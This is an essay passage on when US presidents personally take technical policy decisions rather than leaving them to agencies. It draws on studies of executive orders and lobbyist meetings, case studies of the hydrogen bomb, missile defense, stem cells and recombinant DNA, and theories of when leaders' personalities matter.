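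Rudalevige, in *Managing the President's Program*, tested that belief with a dataset of proposals that presidents from Harry Truman to Bill Clinton sent to Congress over almost fifty years. He found no steady trend. His theory of contingent centralization also implies that technical proposals tend to stay with the departments. But the data record who drew up each proposal, not how much attention the president gave it. A president may have spent very little time on a bill that White House staff wrote, or a great deal on one from a department.

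*Agency Input as a Policy-Making Tool* examined presidents' proposals from 1949 through 2010 and found that those with agency input had more success in Congress. Agency experts may improve the bills and reassure legislators. But presidents may also give their most contentious plans to their own staff, and those plans would struggle in Congress whoever wrote them.

Agencies have done much of the work on executive orders, even though these look like the most personal kind of policymaking because a president can issue one without a vote. For his later book *By Executive Order*, Rudalevige used archives to trace who had written a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders issued from 1937 through 2004. According to Notice & Comment's *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, departments and agencies did most of the work on about six in ten. They produced 44% to 49% almost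 entirely on their own. Rosenblum's *Pluralizing the Executive* reports that the president's staff were mainly responsible for only about 20%. These figures don't show exactly how many of the ideas began in agencies, because an agency may draft an order at the president's request.

Agencies also had a say in orders that came from the White House. The typical order took 33 days to prepare, and one took more than four years. Rudalevige found another 237 orders that were never issued, most commonly (in 37% of cases) because agency officials objected.

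Rudalevige expected executive orders to follow the same division of labor as proposals to Congress, with presidents relying on their own staff for their main priorities. The results broadly fit this expectation. White House staff more often took the lead on significant orders, especially those meant to get ahead of Congress, and agencies with a strong reputation for expertise wrote more of their own orders. The finding about agencies is only indirect evidence about complexity, because an expert agency can also write a simple order.

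Even when White House staff take over an order, the president may have little to do with it. Notice & Comment also describes research by the legal scholar Tara Leigh Grove, who interviewed White House officials from the administrations of both Bushes, Obama and Trump. She concluded that presidents are seldom directly involved in preparing orders and other directives. Officials usually argue over the text among themselves, and the president sees it when it is ready to sign, which counts as approval on the four-step scale.

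Rosenblum suggests that presidents accept this slow process because it protects them. If every interested agency has seen a draft, the president is less likely to sign something embarrassing or start a fight by accident. Presidents as different as Dwight Eisenhower, Lyndon Johnson and Ronald Reagan handled orders in much the same way.

It is less certain that this still holds, because the sample ends in 2004. By December 2025 Trump had signed more executive orders in his second term than in his entire first term, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders in his second term* (2025). His staff may have written a larger share of them than earlier White Houses did, but the count doesn't show whether that is so, or how many of the orders were his own idea.

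Agencies seem about as likely to carry out an executive order drafted centrally as one they helped write. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* tracked 103 orders from 1988 through 2004 to see whether agencies issued the rules the orders called for, and found little difference overall. The exception was agencies whose legal structure protects them from the president, which were less responsive to orders written without them.

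### Who gets a meeting at the White House?

Interest groups might also bring an issue to the president's attention. *The President Will See Whom Now?* (Miller 2023) examines whether groups with more money, or closer ties to the president's party, had more White House meetings. Miller matched more than seven million entries in the Clinton and Obama visitor logs with the names of registered lobbyists.

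Groups that gave more in campaign contributions were more likely to get a meeting, but the differences were modest. Under Clinton, the chance of at least one meeting in a given half-year was 50% for a group that gave nothing and 63% for one that gave about $197,000 over two years. Under Obama, the chance of a meeting in a given three months rose from 29% with no contributions to 44% with $337,000. Groups from industries that leaned toward the Democrats, the party of both presidents, were about four percentage points more likely to get a meeting than those from industries that leaned Republican.

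Miller counts a meeting with anyone on the president's wider staff as "presidential engagement", since these people work for the president. That is reasonable for studying an administration but far too broad for studying a leader. He also looked separately at meetings with the president, the vice president, the first lady and the best-paid quarter of the staff. Money and party ties should matter more for these meetings, because these people have less time to spare. He found no clear difference, but this senior group includes so many staff members that we can learn almost nothing about the president from the result.

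Miller quotes an aide to Lyndon Johnson who said that lobbyists preferred Congress because they got only "fifteen minutes once a year with the president". When Miller surveyed lobbyists in 2018, about 91% considered direct contact with Congress very or extremely important, compared with 82% for the agencies and 39% for the White House.

The White House also chose many of its visitors. Among lobbyists who had attended meetings under Obama, 54% said the White House took the lead in arranging them or did so about as often as their own side. Among those who had attended meetings under Trump, 42% said the same. So a meeting may have happened because a group wanted to press its concerns on the White House, or because the White House wanted the group's help with something it had already decided to do.

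### Do presidents follow public attention or create it?

The same problem affects research on salience in general. Presidents can make people care about an issue, but the common view assumes that people start to care first and the president then takes it up.

Rutledge (2009), in *Agenda Setting and Presidential Power in the United States*, examined whether presidents lead or follow the agendas of Congress and the media. Using data that Rudalevige had collected, he counted presidents' policy messages to Congress in 19 policy areas for each month from 1983 through 2000, and compared them with the number of days Congress spent on hearings and the number of stories in the *New York Times*. He then tested whether a rise in one series tended to come before a rise in another. He found that presidents led much more often than they followed.

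Timing does not prove cause. A president may speak about an issue because everyone expects it to come up in Congress next month. The *New York Times* is also an imperfect guide to what voters care about. But if Rutledge is even partly right, a simple correlation between salience and presidential attention will exaggerate how much the public influences presidents, because presidents create some of the salience themselves.

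### What happens to work on a president's priorities?

The issues a president concentrates on do not always get the best analysis. Agencies are supposed to analyze the likely effects of rules with an economic impact of more than $100 million a year. Ellig and Conover (2014), in *Presidential priorities, congressional control, and the quality of regulatory analysis*, used quality scores for these analyses to study "interim final" rules, which an agency puts into force before it has considered public comments. They found significantly weaker analysis for two sets of these rules than for other major rules. Both sets dealt with signature policies of the president, namely homeland security under George W. Bush and the Affordable Care Act under Obama.

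This fits the prediction that an agency will study an issue less carefully once the leader has decided. But these rules also had very tight legal deadlines, and Ellig and Conover attribute the poor analysis to the combination of priority and haste, neither of which seemed to be enough alone. The sample was also small, since their *Appendices to Presidential priorities, congressional control, and the quality of regulatory analysis* list scores for only eight interim final health care rules and five others.

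The Regulatory Review's *Does the president's political party lead to better or worse RIAs?* offers another explanation, that an agency whose mission suits the president may not need such a thorough analysis to get a rule past the White House office that reviews regulations. The weak analysis would then result from lenient review rather than discouraged experts.

Attention cannot make up for a lack of capable staff either. Bednar (2025) found that agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish the rules they planned, even after he accounted for presidential priorities and control. Presidents had trouble carrying out their agendas through these agencies whether or not they had firm control of them. If a president ignores an agency for years, it may therefore be able to do little when its subject suddenly becomes urgent.

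### Where does complexity come in?

Apart from Rudalevige's work, these studies hardly address how technical an issue is. *Salience, complexity, and the legislative direction of regulatory bureaucracies* (Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner, 2003) does. Ringquist and colleagues asked when politicians try to control agencies, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked whether they succeed. They examined the use of legislation to direct four federal regulatory agencies from 1949 to 1996, and found that salience and complexity helped predict it.

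That supports Gormley's idea that the two dimensions shape who gets involved. But the study concerns legislation, and a president can push an agency in a new direction without a new law. Congress can also divide technical subjects among specialized committees, which a president cannot do with his or her own time. Lavertu's study is also limited to what Congress did. He found that public attention predicted how much discretion Congress gave the executive branch far better than the measures of conflict between president and Congress that other scholars had used.

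In *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success*, Canes-Wrone and de Marchi argue that an issue's salience and complexity determine how far a popular president can turn approval into success in Congress. This could affect which issues a president thinks are worth the effort, but they do not try to explain which decisions the president makes personally.

### How well does the common view hold up?

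The claim that presidential attention is scarce is well supported. Most agencies get little attention from the White House, and an agency is more likely to get it if it handles something the president has promised or something that has gone badly wrong. The enforcement survey and the significant executive orders both support this, but the evidence from nominations is weak.

The evidence that public concern is the reason is weaker. Researchers usually identify a president's priorities from speeches and campaign documents, which reflect what voters want but also what the president and the party want. None of the studies of the White House directly compares the issues it focused on with those the public considered most important at the time.

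There is even less evidence that complexity keeps decisions in the agencies. The evidence is mainly the finding that expert agencies write more of their own executive orders, along with research on Congress.

The best evidence suggests that when a decision leaves an agency, the president's staff usually settle it and the president approves the result. But if a president personally settles five or ten large questions a year, those decisions would barely show up in a survey of thousands of officials or a sample of orders spread over seven decades. They could still be the decisions in which a president's temperament matters most, and finding them requires records of particular cases.

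## Which technical decisions have presidents taken themselves?

Three technical decisions that presidents made themselves are unusually well documented: Harry Truman's on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, Ronald Reagan's on missile defense in 1983 and George W. Bush's on embryonic stem cells in 2001. These cases alone can't show why presidents made the decisions themselves, because they were picked for that outcome. Explaining it requires comparing them with a technical issue that was also in the news but stayed with an agency, such as the rules for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

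### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. When the technique became practical in 1973, biologists worried that it might turn a harmless laboratory bacterium into a dangerous one. They agreed on voluntary limits, notably at a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, then wrote detailed rules on which experiments to prohibit and how tightly laboratories should contain the others. Few people outside biology could judge the rules.

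In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson admits that a few months after becoming NIH director in 1975 he had barely heard of restriction enzymes, which biologists use to cut DNA. He could legally issue guidelines for NIH-funded scientists without consulting the public, but he held a public hearing because he expected criticism whatever he did and thought an open discussion would ease tensions. The NIH issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976.

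The controversy over recombinant DNA research made the front pages. Local hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other cities added to the sense of urgency, and members of the next Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. But President Gerald Ford did very little. In May 1976 the NIH wanted him to tell the relevant federal agencies to coordinate their work through a committee, but "no words emanated from the White House", writes Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director. In July two senators, Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits, urged Ford to extend the guidelines to all federal and private research. Ford finally wrote to the agencies in September. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* credits Fredrickson with persuading him to set up the committee.

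Ford's involvement counts as "approved" on the four-step scale. He seems to have received a single proposal for getting departments to work together, which is a typical White House task, and no options for containing bacteria.

The president let Fredrickson, an agency head, make decisions that were not purely technical. Fredrickson had to weigh possible risks to the public against the freedom of scientists. A 1969 law required agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before doing anything likely to affect the environment significantly, and preparing one could take years. Fredrickson issued the guidelines before publishing one because he feared that scientists would otherwise abandon their voluntary limits and that some communities would ban the research.

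As public interest grew, control moved up from the NIH, mostly to its parent department. When the NIH revised the guidelines in 1978, the department's general counsel led a detailed review, and the secretary took over the power to appoint the advisory committee. The Carter administration proposed a law covering all such research, but Congress gradually lost interest after scientists lobbied against the bills.

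### Stem cells

A quarter-century later, another dispute over biological research at the NIH reached the president. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to repair diseased organs, but obtaining them destroys a human embryo. Scientists can keep growing more cells from those they have extracted, and such a supply is called a line. Federal law allowed the research. The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding* explains that the national argument was over whether the government should pay for it.

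A 1995 law barred federal funding for research in which embryos are destroyed. One of Bill Clinton's lawyers concluded that the government could still fund research on cells from embryos that others had already destroyed with private money. Clinton's administration drew up guidelines on that basis but left office before applying them.

Jay Lefkowitz, who advised Bush on stem cells in the White House, recounts the decision in Commentary's *Stem Cells and the President* (2008). He says the decision was legally Bush's alone, although Bush could presumably have let the Clinton guidelines take effect. In February 2001, 80 Nobel laureates wrote to Bush in favor of funding. In March, his health secretary told senators he would be troubled by a law restricting the research, and a Christian adoption agency sued to block the guidelines. Scientists, patients' groups and religious conservatives cared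 intensely about the result. According to The New Atlantis, Bush made stem cells the subject of his first major address to the nation.

He spent a lot of time on the question. He asked Lefkowitz for background reading on the science, other countries' laws and the teachings of the main religions, and called with questions almost every day. At a birthday party for a member of the White House medical unit, he asked every doctor present for an opinion. From June, his chief of staff scheduled regular half-hour sessions with scientists, ethicists and campaigners, all of which ran over time.

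On July 9 Bush met two bioethicists, Leon Kass and Daniel Callahan. Kass objected to using frozen embryos for other people's purposes. But when Bush asked about cells that scientists had already extracted, Kass replied that funding research on those lines would not make the government complicit in destroying the embryos. Lefkowitz thinks Bush's policy began to take shape in this conversation. Late that month Bush told two aides that he had tentatively decided to fund research on existing lines but not on new ones.

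A couple of days later he asked NIH officials how many lines existed. They soon reported more than 30, and their final count was more than 60. The compromise would be of little use to scientists if there were too few lines, though one leading researcher had said that 10 to 15 would be enough. But the count included lines at various stages of development, so it did not show how many would be usable.

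Bush helped create the option he chose. He left the NIH to decide which projects deserved money, but his own rule was specific enough to determine which stem cell lines qualified.

Lefkowitz is more convincing on how much time Bush spent than on his motives. He says political calculation played no part, yet one of the four aides most closely involved was Karl Rove, Bush's main political strategist. During his campaign, Bush had also opposed research that destroyed embryos, as Christianity Today reported in 2001. Lefkowitz writes that the decision "pleased no one", but Christianity Today found that many conservative groups welcomed it as consistent with his campaign pledge.

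### The hydrogen bomb

Truman's decision was much quicker and almost entirely secret. In September 1949 he announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Within weeks, some American scientists and officials were pressing for a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, enough to start a nuclear reaction.

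Nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear program, consulted its General Advisory Committee of leading scientists. In *General Advisory Committee’s Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, the committee's chairman, Oppenheimer (1949), reported a better than even chance of success within five years, but said that only a full test could show whether the bomb worked. All eight members present opposed an all-out program. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, and warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too, and thought that the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

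The AEC usually decided for itself, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new weapon. This time its five commissioners sent the question to Truman. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) explains that they did so because the bomb's destructiveness raised military, diplomatic and psychological questions they could not settle themselves. They were also divided. Three, including Lilienthal, the chairman, advised against developing the bomb at that time. The other two wanted to try secret talks with the Soviet Union and go ahead if these failed, provided the military agreed.

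According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed forces, complained that the scientists had already strayed too far from technical matters and had no business advising on strategy.

Hardly any voters knew that Truman was deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the case in The New York Review of Books in 1982. A senator let the secret slip on television on November 1, but the first detailed press accounts appeared only in mid-January. A small circle, however, cared about little else. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief in favor of the bomb and hinted at trouble in Congress if he refused. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint that the military was in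 effect "blitzing" him into a decision, though he seems to have had little doubt what it would be.

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson for a joint recommendation. By January 19 the Joint Chiefs had persuaded him to go ahead, and he let Acheson know that he wanted the report soon because the story was spreading. When the three men brought it to him on January 31, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They nodded, and he said in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Bundy says Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

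Truman approved a single recommendation at that meeting, but he had earlier chosen between conflicting recommendations. Good Authority points out that advisers also try to anticipate what a president wants when they draw up options. Acheson knew that Truman wanted a prompt report, so the agreed recommendation may partly have reflected Truman's own wishes.

In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that he had told the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". In his letter to Lilienthal, summarized in Nonpro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he asked the AEC to find out whether the bomb was feasible. The AEC and the Defense Department were to decide the scale and pace of the work together.

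That division of labor did not last long. On the same day, Truman ordered a review of national strategy, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The document behind that order raised the question of whether a program to test feasibility would prejudge larger decisions. In March, before officials had finished the review, Truman secretly ordered an all-out program. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) attributes this second order partly to the case of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Later, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Acting Secretary of Defense Foster asked for another high-level review because he thought the approach might now succeed and the effort should grow. The pace of the work, which had looked like a detail for the agencies, became a strategic question again once the threat or the technology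 seemed to change.

### Missile defense

Reagan went further than Truman by announcing a program that most of his government had not examined. In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, he called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" (*The Star Wars Speech*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004). The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars".

The technical question was whether any system could reliably destroy missiles before they landed. Reagan had first discussed this with his science adviser, George Keyworth, about two years earlier. According to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, a task force that Keyworth appointed told Reagan early in 1983 that the idea seemed feasible. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* describes a White House science panel's advice as lukewarm.

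On February 11, 1983, Reagan discussed the idea of missile defense with the Joint Chiefs, and a few people in the White House then developed it. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* reports that Shultz and Weinberger, the secretaries of state and defense, learned the full plan only in mid-March and that there was no real policy debate. The usual departmental review would at least have slowed the plan. White House insiders told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that Reagan deliberately avoided this review because he expected the government's experts to reject the proposal. There is little sign that anyone gave him alternatives to compare.

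The accounts disagree about who wrote the passage. In the Los Angeles Times version, Reagan wrote it himself at Camp David and consulted only Keyworth and Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser. SpaceNews says McFarlane was the principal drafter and showed the speech to Keyworth only on March 19, four days before Reagan gave it. Air & Space Forces Magazine also says McFarlane wrote the draft, which Reagan then reworked by hand. This version seems most likely because the National Archives' *A Call for a Bold Defense* (1983), a surviving draft, includes Reagan's changes. In *Diary Entry* (1983), Reagan recorded about 72 hours of work on the speech, "right down to deadline".

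The sources also disagree about the Joint Chiefs' role. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) cited their advice, but the Los Angeles Times reported that nobody had consulted them about the speech. In a memoir extract from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Shultz recalls that the Joint Chiefs and Weinberger had an earlier preview of what was on Reagan's mind. Reagan's account and the newspaper's can both be true, since the Joint Chiefs could have known the general idea without knowing that he was about to announce it.

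Reagan therefore seems to have started the policy, although the physicist Edward Teller and others had been promoting missile defense for some time. He also created much of the issue's salience. Shultz writes that the idea seemed outlandish before the speech and became the agenda for debate afterward. Time reported that the White House cared more about political impact than careful study.

One diplomat in ADST's collection of recollections says that civilian officials at the Defense Department then handled the details, "to the extent there were any". In his view, Reagan acted from an aversion to nuclear weapons, while these officials wanted to undermine arms control, especially the 1972 treaty restricting missile defenses. He plainly disliked them, so his account of their motives needs some caution. But his account shows how people who fill in the details of a leader's policy can use that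 policy for a different purpose.

### Do presidents take the value question and delegate the rest?

In all three presidential cases, the president decided a question that he could state in one sentence without technical language, while others worked out the physics, the engineering and the grants. Truman asked whether the United States could do without a weapon that the Soviet Union might build. Reagan asked whether the country should keep relying on the threat of retaliation. Bush asked whether taxpayers should support research that depended on destroying embryos.

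This suggests an answer to the puzzle of issues that are both salient and complex. The Aghion–Tirole model treats each issue as a single unit that takes more or less effort to learn about. But if a president can separate a question of values or strategy from the rest, that question may be much easier to learn about than the whole issue. The president can then decide it and leave the specification to the specialists.

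A decision that involves values does not always go to the president. Fredrickson made a value choice too, and Ford left it to him. Stem cells are a useful comparison because the same agency was involved and both subjects were in the news. People argued about recombinant DNA largely in terms of risk, which biologists could claim to judge, and the NIH had its guidelines ready before the dispute reached its height. In 2001 few people thought biologists were specially qualified to say what an embryo was worth. This probably explains part of why Bush made the decision himself and Ford did not, but the cases differ in other ways. For example, religious conservatives were an important part of Bush's support, while recombinant DNA did not divide the parties so clearly.

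The presidents' decisions also involved questions of fact, not only values. Truman's choice depended on whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, Reagan's on whether missile defense might work, and Bush's on the number of stem cell lines. Truman and Bush accepted an answer from others, but Reagan seems to have expected an unwelcome answer from the government's experts and avoided asking them.

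Almost any policy also looks like a choice of values once the technical details are forgotten. A fairer test would identify the value question in many technical issues beforehand, then check which of those issues presidents took up.

### Rival explanations

Something else about these cases might explain why the president decided. The table compares them on four possibilities.

| | Recombinant DNA | Stem cells | Hydrogen bomb | Missile defense |
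|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No | No | Yes | Yes, until the speech |
| Disagreement among experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time pressure | Yes | Some | Yes | Mostly self-imposed |
| Strong personal interest | No sign | Yes | Little sign | Yes |

Secrecy kept potential critics away from Truman and Reagan, and left Truman with less analysis than he could have had. But a president can take a technical decision himself without secrecy, as Bush did on stem cells after he consulted widely and people argued about the issue in public for months.

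Experts disagreed in all four cases, so disagreement alone does not bring a decision to the president. Disagreement may matter more when it divides the people with the authority to decide. Fredrickson could settle the recombinant DNA guidelines himself after hearing both sides, whereas the five AEC commissioners had split three to two. According to Columbia News, Ken Young and Warner Schilling trace the hydrogen bomb dispute to the competing interests of the AEC, its weapons laboratory, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. If they are right, even a united commission might not have settled it.

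Time pressure seems to leave a decision to whoever is ready to make it. Truman hurried because McMahon's committee was preparing to act and the press was finding out. At the NIH, however, fear that scientists would stop observing their voluntary limits led Fredrickson to act faster on his own.

Personal interest explains Reagan's and Bush's involvement well, but it explains less about Truman's, since he apparently didn't hear of the hydrogen bomb until October 1949. None of the four explanations fits every case. The division between values and specification doesn't fully explain why presidents became involved either, and better describes what they did once they were.

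### The option that nobody developed

Separating the strategic question from the technical one can also hide options that depend on both. Bundy argued that Truman faced a false choice between renouncing the hydrogen bomb unilaterally and building it as fast as possible. The United States could instead have proposed a ban on testing such weapons. No country could be sure its bomb worked without a test, and other countries could detect a Soviet test from outside Soviet territory. The ban would therefore not have needed inspectors, whom the Soviet Union was sure to refuse.

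Bundy's claim that nobody presented Truman with alternatives of this kind is too strong. The Lilienthal memorandum told Truman, in one sentence near the end, that two of the scientific advisers would renounce the bomb only if the Soviet Union did the same. It also listed among its technical premises the belief that the United States could detect the first Soviet test. Fermi and Rabi connected the two points in the scientific advisers' report, which the AEC enclosed, by arguing that a pledge could work without inspectors if tests were detectable. But nobody developed the idea into a full proposal or pressed it on Truman. The scientists kept to the rules of secrecy, and the officials who worked for Truman's three-man committee mostly followed the concerns of their own agencies.

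Bundy concluded that a president has a duty to understand nuclear questions for himself, because officials seldom analyze them more thoroughly than the president demands. Truman would have needed much longer to do so than the seven-minute meeting at which he approved work on the hydrogen bomb. Bundy conceded that even with more study, Truman might not have decided to seek a test ban, and Stalin might well have refused one.

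## When does it matter who the leader is?

Truman, Reagan and George W. Bush each made a technical decision that officials might otherwise have made. This does not show that their personalities shaped the result, because another president might have made the same choice. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), the political scientist Fred Greenstein separated the question of whether a leader's action affected the result from the question of whether another leader would have acted differently.

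### Greenstein's two tests

A leader's personality changes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without the leader's action and another person in the same post would have acted differently. The first condition is called action indispensability and the second actor indispensability.

The American attack on Afghanistan in 2001 meets one of these requirements but not the other. The armed forces would not have attacked without the president's order, so Bush's action was indispensable. But if Pfiffner is right that any president would have given that order, the attack did not depend on Bush being president.

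Who the leader is can also affect what gets proposed without changing the law. In 1984 Reagan pressed for a constitutional amendment to allow organized prayer in public schools. Many other presidents would not have proposed it, but the Senate voted it down.

In a note, Greenstein adds that, strictly speaking, the test is whether the leader's personal characteristics, rather than the leader, are dispensable. This makes Pfiffner's comparison between Bush and Al Gore over Iraq less helpful. Gore belonged to a different party and would have appointed different people, so he might have stayed out of Iraq even if he had shared Bush's temperament. John McCain, whom Bush beat for the Republican nomination, would be a better comparison for anyone interested in psychology.

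A leader's psychology can directly shape a choice only if the leader is personally involved, but involvement isn't enough. A president who never hears of a decision cannot bring personal beliefs to it, and one who approves the only recommendation presented may be doing what any president would do.

Greenstein, in *Presidents, Their Styles and Their Leadership*, considers the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 the most telling example of a time when it mattered who was president. Some of John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted an immediate air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, while others wanted to get them removed without violence. Kennedy chose the more cautious course and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey in return for their removal.

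The split among the advisers suggests that a different president might have ordered the air strike, since experienced people in the same government, with much the same information, recommended it. Still, an adviser may recommend a strike more readily than he would order one if he had to answer for the result.

### Conditions for personality to show

Ambiguity is probably the most important condition for leaders to act differently from one another. Greenstein drew on psychologist Stanley Budner's list of three kinds of ambiguous situation: new ones with no familiar cues, ones with too many cues to weigh, and ones with contradictory cues. In all three, the situation doesn't determine the response, so people rely on their own habits and beliefs.

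Ole Holsti gave a longer list in 1976, in an essay on how beliefs affect foreign policy. He expected a leader's beliefs to matter more when no standing procedure covers the problem, and when the decision is made at the top of the hierarchy, where constraints are fewer. Information overload has a similar effect, because a leader who cannot read everything has to choose what to ignore. Stress can also make it harder to compare the options carefully.

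Margaret Hermann, a psychologist who studies political leaders, added two conditions about the leader. Leaders with a strong interest in a subject are more likely to take part in decisions about it. Leaders who have little training in the subject have few learned responses to draw on, so they rely more on temperament.

A leader's personality matters most between routine decisions and obvious emergencies, when several courses of action seem reasonable. Dyson, a political scientist, points out that leaders are more or less interchangeable when decisions are routine. They also matter little in an obvious emergency, which he compares to a room on fire, where everyone runs for the door. He borrows the image from Robert Jervis, a scholar of international politics. Greater urgency therefore does not always make personality matter more.

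On this view, the missile crisis left room for the leader's personality to matter because it was urgent but had no obvious solution. The attack on Afghanistan was closer to a case where the leader had only one option. But people may disagree about whether there is only one option. Truman, for example, thought he had no choice about the hydrogen bomb, but Bundy thought he did.

### Which conditions do technical issues meet?

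A complex technical issue meets some of these conditions easily and others hardly ever.

| Condition | Does a complex technical issue meet it? |
|---|---|
| New situation | Only if the technology or the danger is new |
| Ambiguous evidence | Usually, for anyone but a specialist |
| No standing procedure | Seldom, if an agency already regulates the field |
| Decision at the top | Seldom |
| Too much information | Usually |
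| Stress | Mainly in a crisis |
| Leader interested in the subject | Depends on the leader |
| Leader untrained in the subject | Usually |

Complexity therefore tends to keep leaders away from an issue, but it makes their prior beliefs matter more if they step in. Greenstein cites an argument by Robert Lane and David Sears that irrational opinions are more common when an issue is vague or remote, when people debate it in abstract terms, and when an action's consequences are hard to predict. Many technical issues fit this description fairly well. Greenstein thought the same features leave more room for individual differences in general.

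To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two leaders must decide whether a new type of dam is safe. One initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, and the other thinks 50%. Both then receive a warning from engineers.

If the leaders understand the subject, they may recognize the warning as strong evidence, say 100 times as likely to appear if the dam is unsafe as if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the first leader should now think there is a 92% chance that the dam is unsafe, and the second a 99% chance, so they would probably make the same decision.

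If the leaders can't tell a careful engineer from an alarmist, they may treat the warning as only twice as likely if the dam is unsafe as if it is safe. The first leader then puts the chance that the dam is unsafe at 18%, and the second puts it at 67%. Their estimates still differ by almost 50 percentage points because they started with different beliefs, and they might well make opposite decisions.

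Complexity makes personality matter more overall only if leaders still get involved often enough in complex issues. Suppose leaders step in 60% of the time on the simple issue, which they understand, and 15% of the time on the complex one, which they don't. Multiplying these rates by the gap between the two leaders on each issue gives an average difference of about 4 percentage points for the simple issue and 7 for the complex one. If leaders stepped in on the complex issue only 5% of the time, its average difference would fall to about 2 points.

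A leader who cannot judge the evidence may also follow the experts. Most leaders who do this will make the same decision when the experts agree, but when the experts disagree, each leader still has to choose whom to believe. Leaders may then pick the adviser whose general outlook they share, or the one they have known longest.

### Hermann's study of heads of government

Hermann tested some of these ideas in a 1980 study of 45 heads of government. She measured six characteristics: nationalism, belief in one's own ability to control events, need for power, need for good relations with others, complexity of thought and distrust. The leaders' scores were related to their governments' behavior abroad, and this relationship varied with the leaders' interest and training in foreign affairs. This supports the idea that the same trait can matter much more in one leader's decisions than in another's.

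Heads of government would not take personality tests for Hermann, so she inferred these characteristics from what they said. According to Breuning (2022), in *Investigating Leaders*, the early version of the method used a computer to find key words in a leader's remarks, and human coders then scored them in context. The coders produced consistent results, but the study drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

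The complexity of leaders' language changes during crises, so researchers also use it as a sign of approaching war. A low score could therefore reflect either the leader or the situation. Later work found that Hermann's measure was fairly robust over time, though some leaders' scores were steadier than others'. Hermann preferred spontaneous remarks because speechwriters may have written the prepared ones. Breuning notes that several comparisons of spontaneous with prepared remarks, and of public with private ones, support this way of studying leaders, but that researchers still disagree about its validity.

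The office a leader holds may also change how they lead. Breuning describes a study of three Turkish politicians who each served as both prime minister and president. Their characteristics stayed fairly stable, but in their new role they focused less on solving problems and more on building relationships.

### Predominant leaders

Hermann and others later tried to specify when a single person controls a foreign policy decision. Hermann, Preston and colleagues (2001), in *Who Leads Matters*, use the term "predominant leader" for someone who can commit a country's resources and whose decision others cannot readily reverse. Many monarchs, dictators and presidents have this power on paper, but they count as predominant only if they use it on the problem in question. Hermann and colleagues report that powerful leaders have done so under any of four conditions:

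- The leader takes a general, active interest in foreign and defense policy.
- The government sees the problem as a crisis.
- The situation involves high-level diplomacy, such as a summit.
- The issue is of special concern to the leader.

The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco had little interest in foreign affairs and left most of them to his ministers. He took over only when an issue became critical to his regime, as when Spain renegotiated its agreements on American bases. Leaders with less formal power can also become predominant in a crisis, as Margaret Thatcher did when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands.

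Technical complexity is not one of the four conditions. A technical issue could reach a predominant leader because of a crisis, because another country wants to negotiate about it, or because the leader cares about it. But the rule comes from foreign policy, where a government can often act without a new law or a long rulemaking process, so it may predict less about domestic regulation.

Even when one leader is in charge, that leader's beliefs may not explain much. Hermann and colleagues distinguish goal-driven leaders, who interpret events through their own principles, from responsive leaders, who first find out what important groups will support. Rómulo Betancourt, president of Venezuela in the early 1960s, was goal-driven and based his foreign policy on treating democracies as friends and dictatorships as enemies. Eisaku Sato, prime minister of Japan later that decade, was responsive and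 avoided committing himself on a controversial issue until influential groups had reached a consensus.

Knowing what Betancourt believed helped to predict what he would do, but for Sato it was more useful to know what the influential groups wanted. Replacing Sato with another responsive politician might have changed little, but a goal-driven successor might have changed a great deal.

### Personality affects what leaders delegate

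Personality partly determines which decisions a leader makes, because two of the four conditions for a predominant leader are about what interests that leader. We have so far left this out by treating a leader's involvement as something that happens before personality can matter.

Thomas Preston, one of Hermann's coauthors, studied this in *The President and His Inner Circle* (2001), a book on how American presidents since Truman have used their advisers. He found that presidents with a greater need for power wanted more direct control over decisions and delegated less. Presidents with more experience in a policy field took a larger part in shaping policy and relied less on advisers.

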